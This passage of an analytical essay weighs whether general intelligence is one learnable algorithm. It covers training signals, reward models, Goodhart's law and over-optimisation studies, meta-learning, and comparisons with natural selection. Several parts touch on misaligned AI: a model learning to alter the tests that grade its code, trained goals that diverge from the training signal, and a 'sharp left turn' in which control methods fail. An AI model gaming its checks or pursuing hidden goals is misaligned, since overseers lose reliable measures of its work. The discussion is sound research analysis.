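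I think learning explains most of what impresses him. Mathematicians begin their searches with years of training and a library of earlier results. Suppose this knowledge supplies 80 of the 100 bits in the example above. The remaining 20 bits multiply the time by about a million, so the one-second program takes about 12 days to find instead of longer than the age of the universe. If so, a useful general algorithm would spend most of its effort learning which programs are worth trying, and how well it did would depend on what it had learned from.

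### Whether learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no learning method could find the right program for human intelligence by training on examples of human behaviour, at least with any realistic amount of time and data. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation.

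Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many perfect examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that responds to new situations as a human would slightly more often than chance. They prove that a fast method for finding such a program would also give a fast solution to a problem that most computer scientists believe has none. If those computer scientists are right, the resources the engineer needs would grow extremely quickly as the situations become longer and more complicated.

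Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method works quickly for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn than the worst one. To repair the proof, someone would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of actual learning systems, such as their preference for simple patterns.

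I find this objection convincing. If the proof worked without any facts about human behaviour, we could replace the behaviour with the labels "cat" and "dog" and prove that no computer could feasibly learn to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart. Levin similarly observes that travelling salesmen do get to their destinations, even though finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in the worst case.

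Defenders can fairly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy patterns. The success of language models in conversation doesn't show it either, because intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows as problems get larger. A method can handle short conversations and still be hopeless for long projects. The claim remains unproven, and proving or refuting it would take a much better description of human behaviour.

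### Whether finding new uses for things is algorithmic

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that organisms can do something no algorithm can, however much time it has. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but nobody could list all its uses, because they depend on what else is around and what someone wants. The uses have no natural order, and we can't deduce one from another. The three argue that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities its programmer has fixed in advance, so it can never discover a truly new use. Since general intelligence includes making such discoveries, they conclude that no algorithm can have it.

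The argument's weak step is the inference from "nobody can list an object's uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find one". A program doesn't need a list of uses if it can act, observe the result and keep what works. A robot with ten possible movements has $10^{50}$ ways to make 50 of them in a row. Its programmer chose the ten movements, but she doesn't know what most of the sequences would do to a screwdriver and a tin of paint.

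A well-known counterexample is an experiment Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002, in which a computer evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits was instead a radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from nearby computers. Nobody had listed "aerial" among the uses of a circuit board track, and nothing in the program represented radio waves.

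Roli and colleagues could answer that Bird and Layzell chose the goal, while an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep itself alive. That difference is real, but it concerns where goals come from and doesn't show that an algorithm can't find new means to a goal. They could also argue that the physical world does something no computer could simulate, but that would need separate evidence.

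### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, simpler methods that could use more computing power repeatedly overtook programs built on researchers' own understanding of a task. Building in that understanding helped only for a while. Deep Blue won at chess through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

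The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had built human knowledge into the leading image-recognition networks, whose architecture assumes that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. In his view, human ingenuity had moved from the solution to the design of the network.

Later results mostly favour Sutton, though the more general method needs more data. Goldblum and colleagues compared a network of the kind Brooks described with a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images. The transformer did worse on small datasets but better on a large one. Built-in knowledge seems to substitute for data, and it matters less as data become plentiful. The researchers also combined the two networks, favouring the first unless the data supported the transformer, and the combination did well on both small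 and large datasets.

AI methods became much more general within a few years. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, noted that AlphaGo couldn't play chess and that the quiz program Watson couldn't drive a car, and concluded that no single algorithm did well in more than one such domain. The broadest success he could describe was a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. By the time of Goldblum's paper, transformers were handling text, images and tables, which had once needed separate specialised methods. Goldblum and colleagues also show how short the code for an architecture can be, citing a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits into 280 characters, not counting the large software library it relies on.

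The Atari program used the same architecture for all 49 games but learned each one separately, so it produced 49 players rather than one system that could play every game. This supports the existence of a general learning algorithm, which is all that Sutton's argument requires. Evidence of a single trained mind would require one network to learn a 50th game faster because it already knew the other 49.

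Critics can also point to what engineers still add. Language models use calculators, search engines and programs for checking code. Developers train them further on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the models improve most in those subjects. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm, but its programmers supplied the rules of each game and a procedure for searching possible moves. A doctor can't search through treatments that way because she has no exact rules for what the patient's body will do next.

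How much these additions count against a general algorithm depends on who makes them. If a model uses a calculator or writes a program without being told to, the general method has solved the problem, just as a person who works it out with a pencil has. But if engineers have to build a new tool or set of exercises for each subject, the engineers are supplying part of the intelligence. Similarly, a learner that can be trained on existing text is more general than one that needs experts to prepare thousands of graded problems first.

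### What would settle the matter

This suggests a way to test the practical claim. Researchers would fix a learning algorithm, publish its code, and only then ask specialists in many fields to choose the tasks, including physical ones such as repairing a bicycle. For each task they would compare it with the best specialised method, giving both the same data and computing power. They would also record everything that people had to add for that task, such as code, tools, hand-made exercises and adjustments to the settings. If the total human contribution for $N$ fields is roughly

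$$a + bN,$$

then $a$ is the general algorithm and $b$ is the cost of each new field. A $b$ close to zero, with results as good as the specialists', would be strong evidence that a general algorithm exists. If $b$ stayed large however much data and computing the algorithm had, intelligence would look more like a collection of methods. Companies have most of the figures needed for a rough estimate of $b$, but they rarely publish how much work goes into preparing a model for a particular subject.

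The test couldn't show that the algorithm would work in every possible world, which the theorems of Wolpert and Legg already rule out. It also wouldn't answer Levin's question about the constants, which needs a proof. Roli and colleagues would have to say in advance what they expect to happen when a robot with a fixed program meets objects that its programmers never considered. If the robot used one of these objects in a way that surprised everybody, and the researchers replied that the use must have been in the program all along, it is hard to see what observation could count against their claim.

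## Whether a training signal can specify intelligence

Even a general learning algorithm needs a training signal, and none of the signals that AI developers mainly use refers to intelligence. These signals reward a language model for predicting text, for giving answers that people prefer, and for getting checkable answers right.

### What present training rewards

Training usually starts with prediction. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and training reduces its average loss, which is the code length per token when the text is compressed using those probabilities. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so where a text wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, training rewards the model for predicting "Sydney".

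Developers then use human preferences. Raters choose between two answers to the same question, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer $y$ a number $\hat r(y)$ that fits these choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set out the standard assumption, which is that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

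$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))}}.$$

If one answer's $\hat r$ is 1 higher than another's, raters should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, they should prefer it 88% of the time. The language model then learns to give answers with a high $\hat r$, with a limit on how far it can drift from its original behaviour. This training rewards what the reward model predicts raters will like, which may differ from what they actually like and from what is correct.

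In mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer, so the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers often add a finer-grained score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes rewards for agents that search for information. One of these rewards is a score for the answer plus a quarter of a score for progress in finding the right material, with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets a reward of 0.75, while an answer that scores 0.7 after a search that made no progress gets only 0.7. The bonus helps because training compares several attempts at the same question, and if they all get the same answer score, that score alone gives no reason to favour any of them.

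Developers are therefore optimising intelligence only indirectly. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its score on the training signal. If being able to add improves the score, and the learning algorithm can find a way of adding, training will tend to produce a network that adds. How capable the network becomes depends on what the tasks require, what the algorithm can find, and whether there is an easier way to get the same score.

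### The thesis that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that general intelligence can be produced indirectly. In a rich enough environment, they claim, maximising a single simple reward would produce perception, language, social intelligence and the rest, although the reward is not defined in terms of any of them. This is much stronger than the claim, which they also accept, that a designer could in principle invent a separate reward for each ability, such as a point for every object correctly named.

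Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents could become generally intelligent by learning through trial and error to maximise a reward. They think the choice of reward matters little, because even a trivial one can call for many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves about where they are. An agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects would benefit from understanding tides, persuading people to help and eventually setting up a pebble company.

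The best example in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, which received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which researchers had once treated as separate problems. The paper also argues that other signals are not enough, because prediction doesn't choose actions and imitation mostly limits a system to what people already do. Similarly, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

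TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is too vague to mean much and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is partly right. If an environment gives the most reward only to agents that use language, an agent with the most reward by definition uses language. The thesis becomes informative only with a claim about which environments are like this and whether a practical algorithm would get close to the maximum. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience learning would take, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments.

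Suppose the pebble collector can pick up 1,000 pebbles a day by walking along the beach. A quarry would yield a million a day, but only after two years in which the agent collects none. Every small step towards the quarry lowers the reward, so an algorithm that makes small changes and keeps only those that raise the reward will stay on the beach. An agent that could already reason about quarries would do better, but the reward was supposed to produce that reasoning. Developers of language models avoid much of this difficulty by training on human text before they use rewards, so the success of these models is weak evidence that reward alone would have been enough.

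The thesis also supports the single-quantity view less than it might seem to. Silver and colleagues expect different rewards in different environments to produce different forms of intelligence, with abilities that can't be compared. One kind of training signal could produce all of them even if no single scale could rank them.

### Whether one number can express every goal

An older claim by Sutton, the *reward hypothesis*, concerns what rewards can express. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. Given some assumptions about how to compare policies, a suitable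 reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third option doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
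- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number, γ, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice and guarantee that a number can represent the value of each history. A designer could then set each reward equal to the change in that value, but might need to remember the whole history to calculate it. The fifth condition makes a *Markov reward* possible, which depends only on the latest step. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is what follows, the value $u$ satisfies

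$$u(t \text{ then } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Some simple tasks fail the fifth condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example that we can picture as a robot going back and forth between two rooms. In each room it presses a red or a blue button, which has no effect on where it goes next. We want it to settle on a different colour for each room, and don't mind which room gets red. A Markov reward can pay a fixed amount for each combination of room and colour. Write $V_{RB}$ for the robot's total if it always presses red in the first room and blue in the second, and so on. Then

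$$V_{RB} + V_{BR} = V_{RR} + V_{BB},$$

because both sides contain the same four payments. The two policies we want therefore can't both earn more than the two we don't want.

We could solve this by rewarding the robot whenever it presses a different colour from last time, but someone has to keep a record of the previous press. So the example shows only that a reward based on the latest step alone cannot express the task. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient procedures that find a Markov reward for a given task and environment or establish that none exists.

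### Whether intelligence needs several rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept much of the case for reward but deny that a single number is sufficient. Intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and maximising a weighted sum of them can rule out good compromises. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three driving styles. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. If speed has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced style.

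The designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which does select it and is still a single number. No single number can represent the ordering if any gain in safety, however tiny, outweighs any gain in speed, and both can vary continuously. Such a strict priority violates continuity. Several rewards can express more than one can. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can mark out any chosen set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no randomness. For the robot, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and the designer would require some of each.

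Ordinary rules can also violate the conditions. Suppose a firm wants its deliveries to be as fast as possible while keeping its average accident rate under a limit. On its own, a fast but dangerous van breaks the limit, so the firm prefers a slow one. If half the deliveries go by a very safe train, the average falls below the limit and the firm prefers the fast van. Mixing the same third option into both choices has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues analyse a case like this and conclude that such constraints don't always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could instead conclude that the notion is too narrow, since firms and governments often set such rules. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals whose parts can't be compared.

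None of this refutes the thesis that reward is enough, because that thesis needs only one reward that demands intelligence, not a reward for every goal. Vamplew and colleagues agree that one number could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. Their more damaging objection is that an agent trained on one number adapts slowly when priorities change. If a taxi's owner starts to care more about safety, a taxi that has learned only from a combined total for speed and safety has no record of which habits were safe. A taxi that learned about the two separately can adjust almost at once. Animals seem to work in the second way, with separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, even though natural selection favours them for reproductive success alone.

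### When a measure becomes the target

Whatever number designers choose, it is only a measure of what they want. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This happens even when nobody cheats. Suppose that a system's test score is

$$S = A + N,$$

where $A$ is its ability and $N$ is luck, both measured from the average. They are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. If we know only that a system scored $s$, we have no reason to credit ability with more of the score than luck, so on average each contributes half:

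$$E[A \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

If the variances differ, ability's share is $\sigma_A^2/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2)$, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the variances of ability and luck.

If a system's score is the sum of its ability and luck, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 systems will score about 46 points above average, but its expected ability will be only about 23 points above average. For the highest-scoring of a million systems, those figures rise to about 69 and 34. Selecting from more systems therefore still improves ability, although the score overstates the winner's ability by more points.

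Rare, large errors are worse, because they can make harder selection produce a worse result. Suppose a marking bug also adds 1,000 points to the score of one system in 1,000, whatever its ability. The highest-scoring of 100 systems then has an expected ability of about 16, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 has an expected ability of only about 11. This is because around ten of the 10,000 will have the bug, and the winner will be the highest-scoring of those ten. Without the bug, the winner's expected ability would be about 27.

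In these examples we only choose between fixed systems. Training changes the systems, and a system can learn to raise its score without becoming more capable. A model might learn to give long, confident answers because raters like them, or a programming model might learn to alter the tests that check its code. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a bug, training rewards that attempt and makes similar ones more common.

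We can tell luck from a learned trick by testing again. The lucky winner that scored 46 should score about 23 on a fresh version of the test. A system with a trick will keep its high score on every version with the same weakness, so averaging over more of those versions won't reveal the trick. Detecting it requires measuring the ability in a different way.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiments needed too many ratings to collect from people, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, or by reinforcement learning. The gold model's score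 for these answers rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gain would peak when $d$ is about 2.7 and return to zero at about 7.4.

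In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same formula fits over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers, an easy feature to exploit, did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and his co-authors found no clear law for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to pick the best answer from sets of different sizes, up to all 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached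 at any set size.

In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, the data are the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The experiments fitted this well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. On either curve, each tenfold increase in data adds no more than the previous one did.

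The slow growth has much the same cause as in the example of ability and luck. Aouad and colleagues think that optimising a reward is like using noisy comparisons to choose the best of many normally distributed values, and the best of a larger sample is only slightly better. In both this study and Gao's, the "true" objective was another model's score. The studies show how quickly a proxy for a known scorer stops being useful, but nobody has such a scorer to check a proxy for intelligence against.

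### Whether learning ability can be the target

If skill at known tasks is the wrong target, designers might try to train for the ability to learn. *Meta-learning* does this by training a system on many tasks, each of which it has to work out as it goes. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a network with a memory trains on many separately sampled environments, normally starting each one with its memory blank. Training maximises only the network's expected total reward.

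A simple case shows why this can produce learning. An agent gets ten pulls on two levers. One lever always gives a point and the other never does, and which is which changes at random between games. An agent that always pulls the left lever averages 5 points. One that switches after a failure averages 9.5, because half the time it wastes a single pull. The reward depends only on points, but training to increase it favours the agent that learns. If the left lever gave the point in every game, training would just as readily produce an agent that always pulled left and learned nothing.

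Meta-learning optimises average reward over the tasks the designer samples. This has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure, except that the designer's choice of tasks replaces the weights based on program length.

A more direct approach, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, is to reward an agent when its predictions improve. If its loss on some data falls from 3 bits to 1, it earns a reward of 2. The agent earns nothing by watching television static, because static stays unpredictable however long it watches. But the agent chooses which data to predict, so it could keep earning rewards by memorising telephone directories. If forgetting is not penalised, it could also forget what it had learned and earn the same reward by learning it again.

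Designers can also hand over the learning rule itself. In reinforcement learning, people usually write the equations that determine how an agent changes after a success or failure. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presented a method for finding an entire rule from data. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a larger attempt at Google DeepMind, which goes like this:

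1. A neural network, the meta-network, takes the place of the hand-written rule. It starts with random settings, so at first agents learn almost nothing useful from it.
2. A large population of agents uses it to learn, each in its own environment.
3. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform and calculate which changes to the meta-network would improve that performance.
4. They make those changes and repeat the process.

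The team found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on other sets of games. They found a later rule, Disco103, using a wider range of environments. They tested both rules on further games not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, and that a larger and more varied set of environments produced better rules.

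This is good evidence that a machine can discover a learning rule that works beyond the games used to find it. But the search optimised agents' performance in a chosen set of games, and the tests also used games, so the results don't show whether the rule would help a robot repair a bicycle. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between meta-learning methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, so it is also hard to say how this way of finding rules compares with others.

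Chollet's definition of intelligence counts skill only at tasks that neither the system nor its developer foresaw. Nobody can train directly for that, since choosing a task for training means foreseeing it. Developers can train on some tasks and test whether the learning carries over to others they held back. But each time they adjust the system in response to the results, they are also optimising it for the held-back tasks.

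## How evolution's feedback differs from a designed training signal

People can learn chess, law and programming, none of which existed when human brains evolved. Natural selection produced this ability without any signal that specified it. People who argue about AI therefore often cite evolution as evidence, and the strength of this evidence depends on how closely selection resembles training.

### What selection acts on

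An organism's *fitness* is its expected contribution of genes to later generations. Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene variant, and carriers leave 5% more surviving offspring than non-carriers. Ignoring chance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% per generation, so the variant reaches 99% of the population in about 190 generations. The calculation is the same whether the variant improves memory or resistance to a parasite.

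If everyone left the same number of offspring, selection would have no effect, however much they differed in intelligence. The mathematician John Baez states this exactly in *Information Geometry 16*, where the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness.

A better brain spreads only if it leads to more offspring overall. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, according to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026). If a slightly larger brain helps an animal find 3% more food but makes it need 4% more, the animal has less energy left for raising young, and the variant dies out.

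Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that cleverer animals may take longer to mature, and that learning is less useful where most animals die young. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, points out that stable surroundings also favour fixed, automatic behaviour, because it is reliable and uses few resources. General intelligence should therefore spread mainly where conditions keep changing.

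### Why larger brains paid in some lineages

Some biologists think the benefit was ecological. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal cope with problems its ancestors never met, such as a new predator or a failed food supply. Klotz cites a 2007 finding by Daniel Sol and colleagues that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. The need to find food may also have favoured larger brains. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and supplies more energy to run a brain.

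Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that primates needed large brains to keep track of allies and rivals. His evidence is that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. But in DeCasien's data, diet predicted brain size and group size did not. A correlation across species also can't show whether large groups led to the evolution of large brains or large brains made large groups manageable.

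A cultural explanation is that brains became more valuable once animals could learn useful skills from one another. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at tasks such as copying someone's solution. This fits the idea that humans started with a special talent for learning from others and gained much of their other ability by using it.

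These hypotheses are compatible, and each could be right about different lineages. They bear on whether intelligence is a single quantity, because selection for tracking rivals would improve foraging only if the two use some of the same cognitive mechanisms. Researchers have found a general factor in several animal species, which suggests some shared mechanisms, but overlapping abilities could also produce it.

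Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that human ancestors could support larger brains because they saved energy by having smaller guts, which a richer diet made possible. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011 and found no general trade-off between brain and gut size, so the idea may apply to humans without being a rule for mammals.

Klotz, writing in August 2026, questions whether general intelligence has been a success. The longest-lived lineages have nothing like it. Cyanobacteria are roughly 3 billion years old, and horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After an asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed off about 76% of species, the survivors tended to be small animals with varied diets that lived in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they spread into the places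 the dinosaurs had left.

Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs means comparing a single species with a whole lineage. Today's horseshoe crabs aren't the same species as those of 450 million years ago, and humans also have ancestors that were alive then. Only one species has had general intelligence in Klotz's sense, so we can't tell from its record whether the trait shortens or lengthens a lineage's life. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short a time to judge by.

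His better evidence is a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. A large brain can therefore spread within a species by helping individuals while making the species more likely to go extinct, because selection can't act on that risk in advance.

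### Who sets the criterion, and whether it stays fixed

An AI developer chooses the training signal and can change it after seeing what it produces. In evolution, fitness is the number of descendants an organism leaves, and nobody chose it or adjusts it when it leads to an odd result.

What counts as fit also changes during selection. If foxes become faster, a rabbit that used to escape gets caught, although nothing about the rabbit has changed. Biologists call this a *Red Queen's race*, and Shulman and Bostrom note that much of evolution's selective power goes into such contests, like those between parasites and immune systems, which have little to do with intelligence. Ordinary language-model training, by contrast, always calculates the loss on a given text the same way.

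The contrast is weaker for some other kinds of training. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The reward for a win stayed the same, but winning took more and more skill. A designer can therefore recreate an arms race and restrict it to abilities that matter for the task.

### How much information selection supplies

If one offspring in $k$ survives to breed, and survival depends entirely on the genes, selection supplies at most $\log_2 k$ bits per generation. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of 16 children of whom two survive, which is 3 bits. He concludes that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most 1 bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a stricter result from 1995, that any one part of an organism's body or behaviour typically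 gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago, or 300,000 generations at 20 years each. At 1 bit per generation, everything that selection has added to our genes since then would fit into 38 kilobytes. Selection also has to preserve existing genetic information by removing harmful copying errors, whereas a stored neural network doesn't decay. Yudkowsky gives an error rate of about one per 100 million DNA letters copied, which means about 30 errors each time a cell copies the human genome of 3 billion letters for the next generation.

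In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, lets evolution progress much faster. In his model, each gene is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose there are 10,000 genes, each with an even chance of being good. Fitness then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2 = 50$ across the population, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40.

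Without recombination, one lineage eventually replaces the others, and the good genes that only they carried disappear. Recombination lets a child inherit good genes from both parents and produces new variation for the next generation. If the genes reshuffle completely and the population is large, nearly all 10,000 genes will be good after about 200 generations. Each gene starts with an even chance of being good and ends almost certainly good, a gain of 1 bit, so the average gain across all the genes is about 50 bits per generation. This rate grows with the square root of the number of genes.

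This depends on how genes affect fitness. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, finds that sexual populations can take in much more information than asexual ones, but only if the genetic code spreads it across many genes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, also find that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each of many genes. They measure information as the difference between what evolves with selection and what would evolve without it, and prove that the gain per generation is at most

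$$k\,N\,C.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $C$ is a measure in bits of how much fitness varies, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. With 10,000 sexually reproducing animals and $C = 0.001$, the limit is 20 bits per generation. This is much more than 1 bit, but real populations may not come close to the limit.

### Feedback per life and feedback per prediction

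A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that compressed images and speech well, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training averages the feedback over a large batch before changing the weights. The table assumes two million tokens per batch.

| | Human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | Chinchilla's training |
|---|---|---|
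| Steps | About 300,000 generations | About 700,000 updates |
| Feedback in each step | Which individuals left offspring, and how many | Two million scored predictions |
| Most that the result can store | 6 billion bits (genome) | 1.1 trillion bits (weights) |

Evolution and model training take similar numbers of steps, so they differ mainly in the feedback each step provides. A model's loss on one token reflects that single prediction, while an animal's number of offspring reflects everything that happened in its life, including luck. If the animal dies young, its offspring count doesn't show whether the cause was poor eyesight, a weak memory or a falling tree.

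Training also uses the feedback better, because it calculates the *gradient*, which gives the combination of small changes to the weights that reduces the loss fastest. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help. In a network with $n$ weights, a random change of the same size typically goes only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as far in the best direction, and half the time it goes the wrong way. With 70 billion weights, that is about 1/265,000 as far. Keeping the best of 1,000 random changes would increase this distance only about threefold.

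Selection has an advantage where no gradient exists. Engineers can't use a gradient to make decisions such as whether to add another layer to a network, so they often try several versions and keep the best. That part of AI development works much more like selection, though engineers deliberately choose which versions to try.

Evolution also differs from training in that it doesn't set a brain's connections directly. Hledík and colleagues put the human genome's maximum capacity at 6 billion bits and think it probably holds far less information. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, so even the maximum allows only about 0.06 bits per neuron, far too little to specify each connection. The genome guides the growth of a brain that can learn, and each child has to relearn most of what its parents knew. Training changes the network's weights directly, and anyone can copy the finished network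 with everything it has learned.

A trained network can still lose what it learns during use. If it works out the rules of a game during a conversation, it loses that knowledge when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves it or developers use it in later training. The network can therefore have lasting weights and, within each conversation, something like a short lifetime of learning.

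### What human goals suggest about AI goals

People mostly don't pursue fitness itself. They want sweet food, sex and the company of their children. Those desires used to lead to more descendants, but many people now use contraception. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they argued that training could produce a system whose own goal differed from the training signal, as long as both led to the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that even strong optimisation for a simple, exact criterion doesn't create a mind that cares about that criterion.

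Some writers also infer that AI abilities could increase very suddenly, because human technology advanced very rapidly by evolutionary standards. They call such a jump a *sharp left turn* and expect methods of controlling AI to fail when it happens.

Pope (2023) rejects both inferences in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and each person then developed values by learning with them over a lifetime. Someone raised in a modern city is therefore the result of a new training run in that environment, not an already trained system placed in unfamiliar conditions. AI training directly changes the network that will later make the decisions, so developers can reward the behaviour they want, observe the result and correct it.

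Pope argues that human technology took off because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when people died. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only 1/10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers already keep what training produces, so they have no similar store of wasted learning to recover. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems improve AI research or seek out their own training data.

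His account of animals is overstated. He writes that, without human culture, everything a generation has learned is lost when it dies, but Shulman and Bostrom mention wild crows that pass on ways of using tools. Culture seems to have become far more powerful in humans rather than to have begun with them. His figure of two updates per second is also a guess, although the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off.

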